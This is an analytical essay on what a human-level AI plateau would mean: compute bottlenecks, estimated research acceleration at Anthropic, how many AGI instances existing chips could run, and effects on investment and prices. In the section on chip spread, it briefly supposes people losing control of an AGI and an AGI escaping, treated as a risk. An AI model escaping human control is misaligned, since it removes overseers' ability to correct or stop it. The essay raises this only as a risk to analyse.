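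In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate how far researchers can replace compute. Two versions of the analysis gave opposite answers. In the basic version, the two inputs were substitutes, so extra researchers could make up for a lack of chips. When the analysis allowed for the growing size of the best models, the inputs were complements, so extra researchers would soon stop helping. Which version applies depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the models.

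Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around the compute shortage. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs. AI researchers could catch errors before a run starts, stop it once the result is clear, and analyze the results more thoroughly than people have time to. They could also focus on work that needs little compute, such as improving the software around a model, or run small experiments and extrapolate to larger ones. OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

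The last suggestion would be much less useful in an architecture-specific plateau. Extrapolation relies on scaling laws, and this kind of plateau begins when the current architecture's scaling laws stop holding. A new architecture might follow its own scaling law, but researchers would have to train fairly large versions to find out. If they relied on small-scale tests, they might pursue ideas that fail at full size or reject ideas that would work.

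Suppose the available compute allows ten large tests a year and one promising design in 100 works. The search would take about ten years on average, however many AIs proposed designs. More thinking would help only by improving the choice of designs to test. If that raised the success rate to one in 20, the search would take about two years.

### Whether more researchers can produce a new paradigm

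In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI has become central to building AI, but he expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. One reason is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a single number, such as a model's loss, but the best researchers combine many ideas and balance many goals at once, which Lambert thinks is a very different skill. He remembers similar excitement about AutoML, a set of techniques for designing neural networks automatically, which never changed his job.

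He also expects diminishing returns from running many agents in parallel. A researcher gains a lot by directing three or four agents, and some people can make use of 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas. In the formula, Lambert is arguing that x is small. Company politics slows progress a little more, because people will still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of compute.

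AI managers could ease the shortage of human attention, although Lambert thinks they would soon have the same difficulty. His point about similar copies matters more for a plateau, because if a thousand copies of a model share the blind spot that has stalled progress, adding another thousand won't help. Developers could get more variety by training models differently or by mixing models from several companies, but most of these models would still use the same basic method.

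Lambert doubts that automation will bring the paradigm shifts needed for new kinds of AI, such as systems that keep learning after release. He expects AI to make the industry extremely good at hill climbing, which means making small changes that each improve the result. But a plateau might be a point where every small change makes the result worse. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, AI will probably also need new paradigms before it can learn from far fewer examples.

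Patel, the podcaster, takes the opposite view, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. He compares AI research to mathematics, where in about three years models went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems. He argues that success in both fields comes from persistence and from connecting ideas in neighbouring areas, and that a computer can check the results in both. He adds that AI already works about ten times as fast as a person and never has to stop, so one automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human researcher.

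The comparison is fair for a search for more efficient training, because the savings are easy to measure. It is weaker if the plateau comes from the evaluation problem. If AI researchers cannot tell whether one model is wiser than another, they have no score to guide their work, and doing 50 times as much of it would not give them one.

### The evidence of 2026

No company had fully automated its research by November 2026, so these arguments had not been tested directly. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimates at least a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement.

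In the meantime, researchers can measure how much AI already speeds up AI research. Most of the available figures come from Anthropic, and several are based mostly on its employees' opinions.

| Measure | Result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Code produced per developer, spring 2026 | 8 times the level before coding agents | Self-reported by Anthropic |
| Staff estimates of their own output, March 2026 | 4 times higher (median) | Self-reported, survey of 130 employees |
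| Staff estimates of their own output, October 2026 | About 12 times higher (average) | Self-reported, informal polls |
| Speed of improvement, as estimated in the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times the earlier rate | Self-reported by Anthropic |
| Speed of improvement in test scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate | METR's report, using Anthropic's data |

The Decoder reports that Anthropic itself thinks the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that the fourfold estimate is a little high too. Kwa, a METR researcher, points out that the amount of code developers produce depends on how much other work each piece needs. If a researcher spent half their time on other tasks, and each piece of code needed as much of that work as before, even instant coding could only double the output. An eightfold rise suggests that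 developers spend less time on the other work for each piece of code, or that much of the extra code matters less.

The test scores are better evidence because they measure the models rather than the staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. They guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of it, but were very unsure of that number. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's own because it includes unreleased models. METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either could make the acceleration look larger than it was. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute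 or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times during the project and had little confidence in this conclusion.

Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

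The figures allow a rough estimate of x. If AI caused 80 percent of a doubling in speed, it made progress about 1.8 times as fast. If it also multiplied each researcher's output by 12, x would be about 0.24. With the lower estimate of a fourfold gain in output, x would be about 0.42. Both values are probably too low, because employees tend to overestimate their gains and ideas were getting harder to find at the same time. Still, the company's speedup was clearly far smaller than the twelvefold gain for individuals.

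Anthropic has been cautious about claiming a doubling. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be automated research. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told investors the next day that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

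A doubling in speed would not show that the loop can sustain itself, because in the formula any increase in research effort speeds up progress, whether or not x is larger than y. To find out which is larger, researchers would have to see whether the speed kept rising as the software improved. Cotra warns in her subtitle that superintelligence could follow within a year if the acceleration compounds.

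*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) argues that an intelligence explosion probably won't happen soon. Naam estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He points to diminishing returns and to how little of OpenAI's research its agents can complete alone, and he saw no sign of runaway acceleration. He also says he could easily be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The essay appeared in September, before METR published its results from Anthropic's unreleased models. It also relies on data from when people still did or directed most of the research, so it is a better guide to 2026 than to a world with human-level AI researchers.

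Nine economists reached a less definite conclusion in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Two of them, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, summarise it in a research note for METR (2026). They list ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data and compute, but find none of the evidence overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They know least about how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, and they call their numerical estimates "very loose".

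The Indian Express reported that METR found Anthropic's researchers used AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. McCandlish summarized METR as concluding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This fits Lambert's view that AI research still depends mainly on intuition and skill at managing complexity.

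### How long the search could take

Suppose that human researchers alone would take 20 years on average to find a method that ends the plateau, and that AI multiplies research effort by 100. If x is 0.5, the search would take two years. With the two values estimated from Anthropic's figures, it would take about three or seven years. A shortage of compute for large experiments could lengthen the search, and better choices of experiment could shorten it. On these assumptions, an architecture-specific plateau would delay progress, but fairly briefly.

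The calculation fails if the missing idea is beyond the AIs. A thousand people who had never learned algebra would be no more likely than ten to invent calculus, and human-level AIs might be just as unprepared to find the next method. The main counterexample is evolution, which produced the human brain without understanding anything, by trying variations and keeping those that worked. The AIs could do the same with neural network designs, and far less blindly, but they would need enough compute for a great many trials.

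The AIs might not be able to tell whether they had reached a fundamental limit or merely lacked the right idea, though a long plateau would be some evidence of a limit. Suppose developers initially saw a 20 percent chance that no method within reach would work, and otherwise expected the search to take three years on average. After five years without success, that chance would rise to about 57 percent, and after ten years to about 88 percent.

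If the AIs did find a new method, progress might resume very suddenly, because developers could run it without waiting for new data centres, on all the chips they had bought during the plateau.

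## How many human-level AIs could run during a plateau

A plateau limits what each copy of an AI can do, but people can still run as many copies as their computing power allows. A company that has just trained a human-level AI already has a great deal of computing power, since the chips that trained the model can also run it. Because training takes vastly more computation than writing a page of text, those chips can run an enormous number of copies at once.

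### What the training computer could run

Pretraining a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, as in the Chinchilla example. The finished model needs only about 2N operations to write a token, because it no longer has to work out how to adjust its parameters. If training takes T seconds, the machine performs 6ND/T operations a second. Dividing this by 2N gives the number of tokens the same machine can write each second:

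(6ND/T) / 2N = 3D/T

If an instance has to write r tokens a second to keep up with a person, the machine can run this many:

Instances = 3D/(T·r)

The number of copies that could run on the training hardware does not depend on the model's size, because a larger model takes more compute to run but also needs a larger machine to train in the same time.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days, or about 3.5 million tokens a second. Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one, so the same hardware could generate about 10.4 million tokens a second. That is enough to run about 1 million instances of the model at 10 tokens a second each.

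Ten tokens is about seven and a half words, which is more than most people can read in a second. *Counting AGIs* puts the average person's reading speed at about 5.3 tokens a second and typing speed at about 1.2. The machine in the example could run about 2 million instances at reading speed, or 9 million at typing speed.

In a published estimate for GPT-4, Tom Davidson, one of the researchers behind the toy model of falling AI costs, assumed about 500 billion parameters, 20 training tokens per parameter, and 115 days of training. With these assumptions, the formula gives about 300,000 instances running at 10 tokens a second each, which matches his figure. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* estimates that the hardware used to train an AGI similar to a language model could run millions of copies of it.

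Developers could also use the same capacity to run fewer instances faster. A machine that can run a million instances at a human pace could, in principle, run 100,000 at ten times that pace. Amodei has predicted that developers will be able to run millions of instances, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

### What would change the number

Matching a person may take far more than 10 tokens a second. A model might have to write out every step of its reasoning, follow several false leads and correct its own mistakes. If it needed 1,000 tokens where a person needed one, the million instances would do the work of only 1,000 people. *Counting AGIs* calls this adjustment "capabilities per token" and considers values from 0.1 down to 0.00001. (The formula printed in the post divides by this number when it should multiply, but the results in its table are adjusted in the right direction.)

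One reader of the post expected the first AGI to need every available trick at once, perhaps including millions of copies working as a swarm, so the training machine might be able to run only one AGI. Another reader replied that such a system would make itself much more efficient within hours or days. A third saw no reason to expect such quick gains from a system only as good as a top human researcher.

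Memory also limits how many instances can run. A chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory to calculate with them, and it can spend more time waiting than calculating. Each instance also needs memory for what it has read so far. *Counting AGIs* cites an estimate that memory limits Nvidia's H100 chip to about 15 percent of its theoretical speed when it runs a model. If the same chips had reached 45 percent during training, the million instances would fall to about 330,000.

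Reinforcement learning has two opposite effects on this estimate. The formula counts only pretraining. If reinforcement learning took as much computation as pretraining, and both stages fitted into the same 100 days, the machine would have to be twice as powerful and could run 2 million instances. But reinforcement learning also teaches models to reason at length, so each instance would need more tokens to do a person's work. If it needed ten times as many, the machine could do the work of only 200,000 people.

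Other factors raise the number. The developer will probably own more chips than it used for the training run, and chips too old for training can still run a finished model. Epoch AI has estimated that companies do best when they split their compute about equally between training and running models, so a company that stopped training could double its number of instances. An instance can also work around the clock, about three times as long as a person with an eight-hour day.

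### The estimates in *Counting AGIs*

*Counting AGIs* starts from Epoch AI's projections of the largest possible training runs, which reach 1.9 × 10^29 operations in 2030. To finish a run of that size in 100 days, a machine must perform 2.2 × 10^22 operations a second. The post then estimates the computing power needed to run one AGI in several ways, with very different results.

| Assumption about running costs | AGIs in 2030 |
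|---|---|
| Same ratio to training costs as GPT-3 | 8,000 to 90,000 |
| Same ratio to training costs as GPT-4 | 52,000 to 5.9 million |
| Equal to the processing in a human brain | 22 million |
| Based on chip speeds, for a model 100 times the size of GPT-4 | 20 million to 225 million |
| No higher per token than for GPT-4 | 6.1 billion |

The estimates based on GPT-3 are low because developers trained it on only about 300 billion tokens, a hundredth of the number in the example above. Training compute divided by the compute needed to generate one token is 3D, so the ratio rises in proportion to the amount of training text. A machine that trained a model in 100 days on the entire effective stock of human text, about 400 trillion tokens, could then run about 14 million instances at 10 tokens a second.

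The estimate of 6.1 billion is high because it assumes that better algorithms will offset all the extra compute needed to run a larger model. That extra compute would be large, since by 2030 the largest training run would be about 9,000 times the size of GPT-4's.

The brain-based estimate assumes that 10^15 operations a second are enough to match a brain, but nobody knows the true number. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) cites a range of 10^16 to 10^18, while a critic of *Counting AGIs* prefers 10^14. Across those values, the 2030 machine could run between 22,000 and 220 million AGIs.

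The post also averages its estimates across methods and years, after removing the ten highest and ten lowest, and gets 61 million. This rises to 1.5 billion if the AGIs work around the clock, there are four separate AGI projects, and training ends. These averages mean little because they depend on how many figures each method contributed. The range is more useful. At the low end, 40,000 to 100,000 AGIs would be like adding the professionals of a mid-sized city to the economy. At the high end, 100 million to 300 million would roughly double or triple the American workforce.

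### Whether the AIs would stay on one company's chips

These estimates mostly cover the chips that trained the first AGI. In the comments under *Counting AGIs*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who prefers the lower brain estimate, argued that the number of AIs those chips could run would probably matter for only a few months. Even during a plateau, the AI could still spread to more computers if someone stole the model, rivals rediscovered how to build it, its maker spent the profits on more computers, or people lost control of it.

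A plateau would make stealing AI models more rewarding. When AI is improving quickly, a stolen model is soon out of date, but a model stolen at the start of a ten-year plateau could still be among the best in the world at the end. Theft doesn't create any chips, though, so it would raise the total number of AIs running only if the thieves had computers that were idle or doing something else.

Rivals would also find it easier to catch up with a leader that had stopped improving. Stewart Hunter and Taylor replied that only a few companies would be close behind, so their rediscovery of the method would multiply the number of AGIs by perhaps two or three. That is reasonable for the first few months. Over a long plateau, more companies would learn the method, and the number of AGIs would depend on the world's supply of chips rather than on any one company's share.

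Byrnes's argument about profits matters most for estimating the size of the AI workforce. A company that could turn rented computing time into skilled work could outbid almost every other customer for that time. If two companies could do this, the chips would run AGIs whichever company won the bidding. Another reader objected that people would first have to decide to buy the work, and that cloud companies had already promised much of their capacity to other customers. The authors agreed that long-term contracts would tie up some of the chips.

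Contracts expire, so they would delay the spread of AGIs but not stop it. Competition could be a bigger problem for Byrnes's argument, because rivals with equally good models would push down the price of AI work and leave each company with less profit to spend on chips. But cheaper work would attract more customers, so the total number of AIs could keep growing even if no company made large profits.

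AI companies can also expand only so far by outbidding other users for computers. Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate that all the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second. *Counting AGIs* implies that the largest training machine of 2025 could perform about 2.8 × 10^19. If both figures are roughly right, taking over every computer in the world would multiply the number of instances by about 36, though many of those computers are home machines poorly suited to running AI. Any further growth would need new chips or more efficient software.

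On loss of control, the authors replied that a barely general AGI would be less likely to escape than a superintelligence. That seems right, but some risk would remain.

### How fast the number could grow

Genewein and colleagues expect that if individual AIs stalled near human level while effective compute kept growing, developers could run millions of AGIs, or more, within a few years. They also cite a rough estimate by MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) that the AI population could grow about 25-fold a year.

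At that rate, a million instances would become 25 million in one year and about 16 billion in three, roughly twice the number of people alive today. But this estimate assumes that recent trends continue, and a plateau might interrupt some of them. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, with chips improving 1.5-fold, spending growing 2.5-fold and algorithms improving threefold. The table shows how many instances an initial million would become if only some of these trends continue.

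| What continues | Yearly growth | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trends, at the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate | 25-fold | 25 million | 16 billion |
| Better chips, more spending and better algorithms | 10-fold | 10 million | 1 billion |
| Better chips and more spending | 3.75-fold | 3.8 million | 53 million |
| Better chips only | 1.5-fold | 1.5 million | 3.4 million |

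Even in the slowest case, the number of AIs more than triples in three years. A rich country's human workforce takes generations to triple, if it ever does. The fastest case could not last long, because two more years of 25-fold growth would bring the total to about 10 trillion.

### Whether a group could surpass its members

Genewein and colleagues argue that large groups of AGIs might surpass human organisations even if no single AGI surpassed a person. They find it hard to see how millions or billions of very fast AGIs could fall short of superintelligence. The AGIs could divide up work as people in a company do, either under central direction or by buying and selling services in a market.

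The claim is easy to support if we count only hours of work. Their standard for superintelligence is to outperform tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on one problem. For 30,000 experts, that is 300,000 years of work. A million instances working around the clock would put in as many hours in about five weeks. But this assumes that each instance is as good as an expert. The DeepMind definition of AGI requires only the ability of a median person, and a million people of average ability could not replace 30,000 physicists.

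#### Coordination

A million expert instances would still have to coordinate. Reading a token takes about as much computation as writing one, so an instance with a budget of 10 tokens a second can process 864,000 tokens a day. Reading one 1,000-token message a day from each of 864 other instances would use up the whole budget. A group of a million therefore needs some way to decide what information each instance receives, such as managers, summaries or prices, and each of these loses information.

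Coordination should still be easier for AIs than for people, since copies of one model can share goals as well as knowledge. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AGI chief executive could talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for layers of managers. The executive would probably do this by running many copies of itself, which would then have to combine what they had heard. This coordination problem may be milder than the one in a human company, where managers have different interests and limited time.

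#### Shared errors

Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose an instance overlooks 10 percent of the errors in a piece of work. If three instances check the work and miss errors independently, about one error in 1,000 will get past all three. If they all overlook the same errors, one in ten will get past them, as with a single checker.

Human organisations benefit from people with different training and experience. Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question whether a group of near-identical language models can get the same benefit. In today's AI groups, the specialists are often the same model given different instructions, and the gains often come from doing many things at once rather than from real specialisation. Developers could train copies on different material. If that produced real expertise, they could make as many copies of each specialist as they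 needed, though the specialists would still share any blind spots that came from the training method.

#### Tasks that cannot be divided

Some work has to happen in order because each step depends on the result of the last. If a project would take one worker 1,000 years and 1 percent of the work is sequential, a million workers would still need ten years to finish it, even though they could do the other 99 percent in less than a day.

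Running fewer instances at a higher speed would help. With 100,000 instances working ten times as fast, the ten-year sequence would take one year, and the rest of the work would go as quickly as before. But developers can't keep trading instances for speed, because there is a limit to how fast any chip can produce one token after another. Physical experiments would not speed up.

Large groups of AGIs should therefore do best on work that is easy to divide and check. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, and one that translated 500,000 lines of code into another programming language in under two weeks. A search for flaws is easy to divide because each instance can examine a different piece of code. A new scientific theory is harder to divide, since it may depend on one mind seeing how a large set of facts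 fits together. Even if each AI's ability were capped, the group could therefore far surpass human organisations at some tasks, though it might only roughly equal them at others.

### What more workers would do to the economy

Restrepo, an economist at Yale, has modelled the long-run effects of AGI in an economy where computers can do every kind of valuable work, given enough computing power. In his model, a task takes either a unit of human labour or a certain amount of compute. The compute needed for each task eventually stops falling, while the supply of compute keeps growing. This fits a plateau well, because the AIs stop improving and only their number increases.

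Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work is essential for growth, meaning that the economy cannot keep expanding unless the amount of this work also grows or its value rises without limit. He suggests this might include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can grow without more of it. It might include crafts, hospitality and, he suggests, academic economics.

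He shows that computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it. If people alone did some essential job, their limited number would hold back the whole economy while compute accumulated elsewhere. Moving some of that compute to the essential job would then raise output. People may keep some supplementary work because the compute needed to replace them could produce more elsewhere.

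In the simplest version, all work is bottleneck work and output is:

Y = A(Q + H)

Q is the supply of compute, H is the compute needed to replace all human workers, and A is the output per unit of compute. Human labour and compute add together, so a shortage of people no longer limits what computers can produce.

Suppose Q and H both start at 1 and compute doubles every year. With A equal to 1, output rises from 2 to 3 in the first year, then to 5 and then 9. Growth is 50 percent in the first year, 67 percent in the second and 80 percent in the third. It approaches 100 percent a year, the growth rate of compute, but never exceeds it. After ten years output is 1,025, and human workers account for only 0.1 percent of it. Their wages have not fallen, because each worker still saves the same amount of compute, but almost all the extra income goes to the owners of computers.

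Output in this example grows very fast without becoming infinite. Restrepo reaches the same conclusion when AGI also does scientific research. Technological progress then depends on the growth of compute, and there is no singularity.

That conclusion depends partly on the model's assumption that the growth of compute is given. In the simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, where AI helps increase the supply of compute, growth can become infinite. A plateau would weaken this feedback, because AI could not get better at research. If chips also stopped improving and the economy spent a constant share of its output on them, compute would grow by a roughly constant percentage each year. Growth would then be exponential, as in Restrepo's result.

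Restrepo's model describes the long run, after computers have taken over all bottleneck work, and doesn't estimate how soon that would happen. It also assumes that computers can control machines well enough to do physical work. Restrepo treats compute as a bundle that includes any energy the work needs, so an economy short of power stations or robots would grow more slowly than its supply of chips. Unlike Kording and Marinescu's model, Restrepo's has no ceiling, because everything needed for automated work can keep growing.

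### Takeoff in four cases

During a plateau, the speed of economic change would depend largely on the supply of compute. Even if chips became scarce, the number of AIs could jump at first. Byrnes pointed out that a company can run an existing AGI on existing chips even if a war has stopped production of new ones. Once the owners of suitable chips had switched them to AGI, the number of AIs would rise only if software became more efficient, and would fall as chips wore out.

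The table compares four cases, each starting with a million instances. The figures for a temporary plateau and a permanent cap assume that the number of instances multiplies by 3.75 to 10 each year. The figure for scarce compute assumes that nearly all the world's computers switch to running AGIs, so it is an upper limit unless software becomes more efficient.

| Case | Growth in each AI's ability | Number of AI workers | Pace of economic change |
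|---|---|---|---|
| No plateau | Continues, and may accelerate as AIs take over AI research | Grows quickly, but better models soon replace the first million | Fastest, with physical work and experiments as the main limits |
| Temporary plateau | Stops for years, then may resume suddenly with a new method | 53 million to 1 billion after three years | Fast in work that AIs can already do, and faster again when progress resumes |
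| Permanent cap on ability | Stops for good, though groups may still improve | 53 million to 1 billion after three years, then slower growth as chips, energy or demand become limiting | Eventually matches the growth of compute and physical capacity, without a singularity |
| Permanent cap with scarce compute | Stops for good | Up to about 36 million as existing chips change use, then little growth | A burst of change, then slow growth, with AIs kept for the most valuable work |

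## What a plateau would do to investment and adoption

The number of AI workers can grow during a plateau only if somebody keeps buying chips and there is demand for the work. A plateau would threaten chip purchases, because investors are paying for data centres partly in the hope of better models. But it could increase demand, since firms would have a stable product to plan around and would probably pay less for it over time.

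### What companies spent in 2026

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment between July and September 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year, much of it on data centres.

Revenue is also growing fast, but from a lower level. AktienCheck's *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026) puts quarterly revenue at $46 billion for Amazon's cloud business and $33.2 billion for Azure, Microsoft's equivalent. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Azure grew 48 percent in a year and that Microsoft still could not meet demand. Microsoft's capital spending that quarter was $45.2 billion, well above Azure's revenue. This comparison slightly understates the return on that spending, because a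 data centre earns money for years. But much of Azure's revenue comes from ordinary cloud services rather than AI, and Microsoft also has to pay to run them.

Some of the companies are now spending more than they take in. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that five technology companies sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the cash they bring in.

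If that estimate is right, borrowing and savings would have to cover about 14 percent of the spending, and the companies' existing businesses would cover the rest. Nervous lenders could therefore slow construction, but it would stop only if the companies also decided that more data centres were a bad use of their own money. AI developers without a search engine or an online shop to support them depend much more on outside investors.

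### How a stall could cause a crash

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told the Guardian that AI might hit an unforeseen obstacle that nobody overcomes quickly, and that a financial crash could follow. He said many of the people investing trillions of dollars expect progress to continue at about its present pace. Landymore reports in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* that Bengio nevertheless considers a stall unlikely.

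The technology analyst Benedict Evans is less worried about the sums. He told the Guardian that the oil and gas industry spends about $600 billion a year. The four companies' plans for 2026 already exceed that figure. He also said that AI can transform advertising, search and software without becoming AGI. This point matters more for a plateau, because a company that expects today's AI to improve its existing business has a reason to keep investing even if the models stop improving.

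A crash would also slow deployment less than it slowed building, because AI runs on all the chips companies own, including those bought in earlier years. Suppose a company's computing power grows 2.2-fold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2025, and a fifth of its chips wear out each year. Each year it must buy new chips equal to 140 percent of its existing stock. If it halved those purchases, its computing power would still grow 50 percent in the next year, and if it cut them by 90 percent, its computing power would shrink by 6 percent.

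If a company went bankrupt, somebody else could buy its chips cheaply and keep running AI on them. According to Thornhill (2025), in *AI's double bubble trouble*, supporters of the boom distinguish a "good" industrial bubble from a "bad" financial one. Investors can lose money in an industrial bubble and still leave useful equipment behind. Thornhill thinks AI is probably in both kinds of bubble at once. Chips don't last as long as railways, so a long collapse in investment would eventually reduce the number of AIs.

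### Investment in the GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model in which investment depends on how much work people expect AI to take over. Spending on chips and research lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more spending. A hypothetical planner chooses how much to invest to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner knows exactly how many tasks each increase in compute will automate.

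In an optional version, the planner is unsure which of several curves correctly relates training compute to the share of tasks AI can do. The curves are identical at first, but all except one flatten before AI can do every task. While AI is still on the shared part, the planner cannot learn which curve is right. Once AI passes the level at which a curve would have flattened, the planner rules that curve out and becomes more confident in the rest.

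In one test in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), the planner sees a 50 percent chance that AI will never do more than 30 percent of tasks and a 50 percent chance that it can do them all. With both this doubt and an assumption that investors receive only part of the benefit of AI research, initial investment fell from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent. That assumption alone had barely changed investment, so most of the fall came from the doubt.

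The amounts are far from realistic. The recommended investment in the basic version is $25 trillion in 2025, over 30 times what the four companies plan to spend in 2026, and Potlogea and Ho are not sure why the gap is so large. The direction of the result is more useful than the amounts. Fear of a plateau can reduce investment long before one begins, but even with a 50 percent chance of one, the case for investing is strong because the possible gains are so large. Potlogea and Ho estimate that workers worldwide earn a total of about $50 trillion a year.

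GATE does not simulate a plateau, since its true curve always reaches full automation. But we can work out what the planner would do if AI stopped at 30 percent of tasks. If a larger training run automated no new tasks, the planner would rule out the optimistic curve and have no reason to pay for an even larger run. Chips for running AI would still be worth buying as long as AI could do more of the work within that 30 percent.

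That remaining work could be very valuable. With GATE's default settings, economic growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. When the model also includes uncertainty, weaker research incentives and workers who cannot change jobs, growth is 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks. Both figures are probably too high, partly because GATE leaves out the time firms need to adopt a new technology.

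### Why it matters whether AI stops at human level

Bengio's warning applies best to a stall below human level. According to Landymore, David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital wrote that only AGI could justify the investments proposed for the next decade. If progress stalled at human level, developers would already have built AGI, so investors would have the technology Cahn said was needed to justify their spending. Those who had hoped for superintelligence might still sell their shares, but the companies would own systems that could do most office work.

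Below human level, much of the cost of using AI comes from its mistakes. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, estimates that leading models do tasks at their 50 percent time horizon for about 3 percent of what a person would cost. If a person charges $1,000 for such a task, an AI attempt costs $30 and succeeds half the time. If checking each attempt costs another $300, getting one success takes two attempts on average and costs $660, of which $600 is for checking. Work from a system as reliable as a skilled person would need no more checking than that person's work does, and the system would be far cheaper to use.

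An AI system that plateaued at human level might earn enough to pay for its own expansion. Suppose the hardware for one AI worker costs $50,000 and lasts five years, so its owner has to replace a fifth of it each year. Suppose also that the owner spends all the earnings left after running costs on more hardware.

| Yearly earnings per AI worker | New hardware bought | Growth in the number of workers |
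|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 80% of the stock | 60% a year |
| $20,000 | 40% of the stock | 20% a year |
| $10,000 | 20% of the stock | None |

The owner would need no outside investors in any of these cases. The sums are also small compared with workers' pay worldwide. AI revenue equal to about 1.5 percent of that pay would come to $730 billion a year, roughly what the four companies are spending in 2026.

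Competition would reduce these earnings. Ma (2026), in *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines*, reports Gary Marcus's warning that hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, could end up like airlines, with high costs, intense competition and small margins. A plateau makes this more likely, because rivals could catch up. But airlines carry enormous numbers of passengers even when their shareholders do badly. Low margins would reduce the number of AIs only if earnings fell below the last row of the table, where companies earn just enough to replace worn-out chips.

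### What firms gain from a stable model

Rapid progress gives firms a reason to postpone large projects. Suppose a company spends $1 million reorganising its work around a particular model and then saves $100,000 a month. It loses $400,000 if a better model makes the new arrangement obsolete after six months, but gains $5 million if the arrangement lasts five years.

A plateau would help adoption most where approval takes a long time. If a hospital tests a diagnostic system for two years, the developer may have replaced the model several times by the end, so the results no longer describe the product on sale. During a plateau, the results would still apply. Insurers could also collect years of records on one model's mistakes, which would help them price coverage for it.

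Firms would get this benefit only once they believed progress had plateaued. Because claims of a plateau in 2024 and 2025 proved false, a sensible manager might keep waiting for a better model long after a real stall began.

### Whether prices would keep falling

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given test score with the most cost-effective models fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They attribute about a threefold yearly drop to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. Over the same period, the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because they were larger and reasoned for longer.

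While models are improving, a customer who always wants the best one may pay more every year. During a plateau, the same customer could wait and get equally good work for less. If prices fell at the rate Gundlach and colleagues found, a $100 task would cost between $1 and $4 after two years.

Other measurements show much smaller price declines. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) matched 21,024 published prices with estimates of each model's ability and calculated how the price of a token changed for a given level of ability.

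| What researchers measured | Yearly change |
|---|---|
| Cost of completing a given task, by Emberson and Roodman | Falls about 13-fold |
| Price of reaching a given test score, by Gundlach and colleagues | Falls 5- to 10-fold |
| Price per token for a given ability, by Zhu | Falls about 40% |
| Price per token of models already on sale, by Zhu | Falls about 7% |
| Cost of running the best models, by Gundlach and colleagues | Rises 3- to 18-fold |

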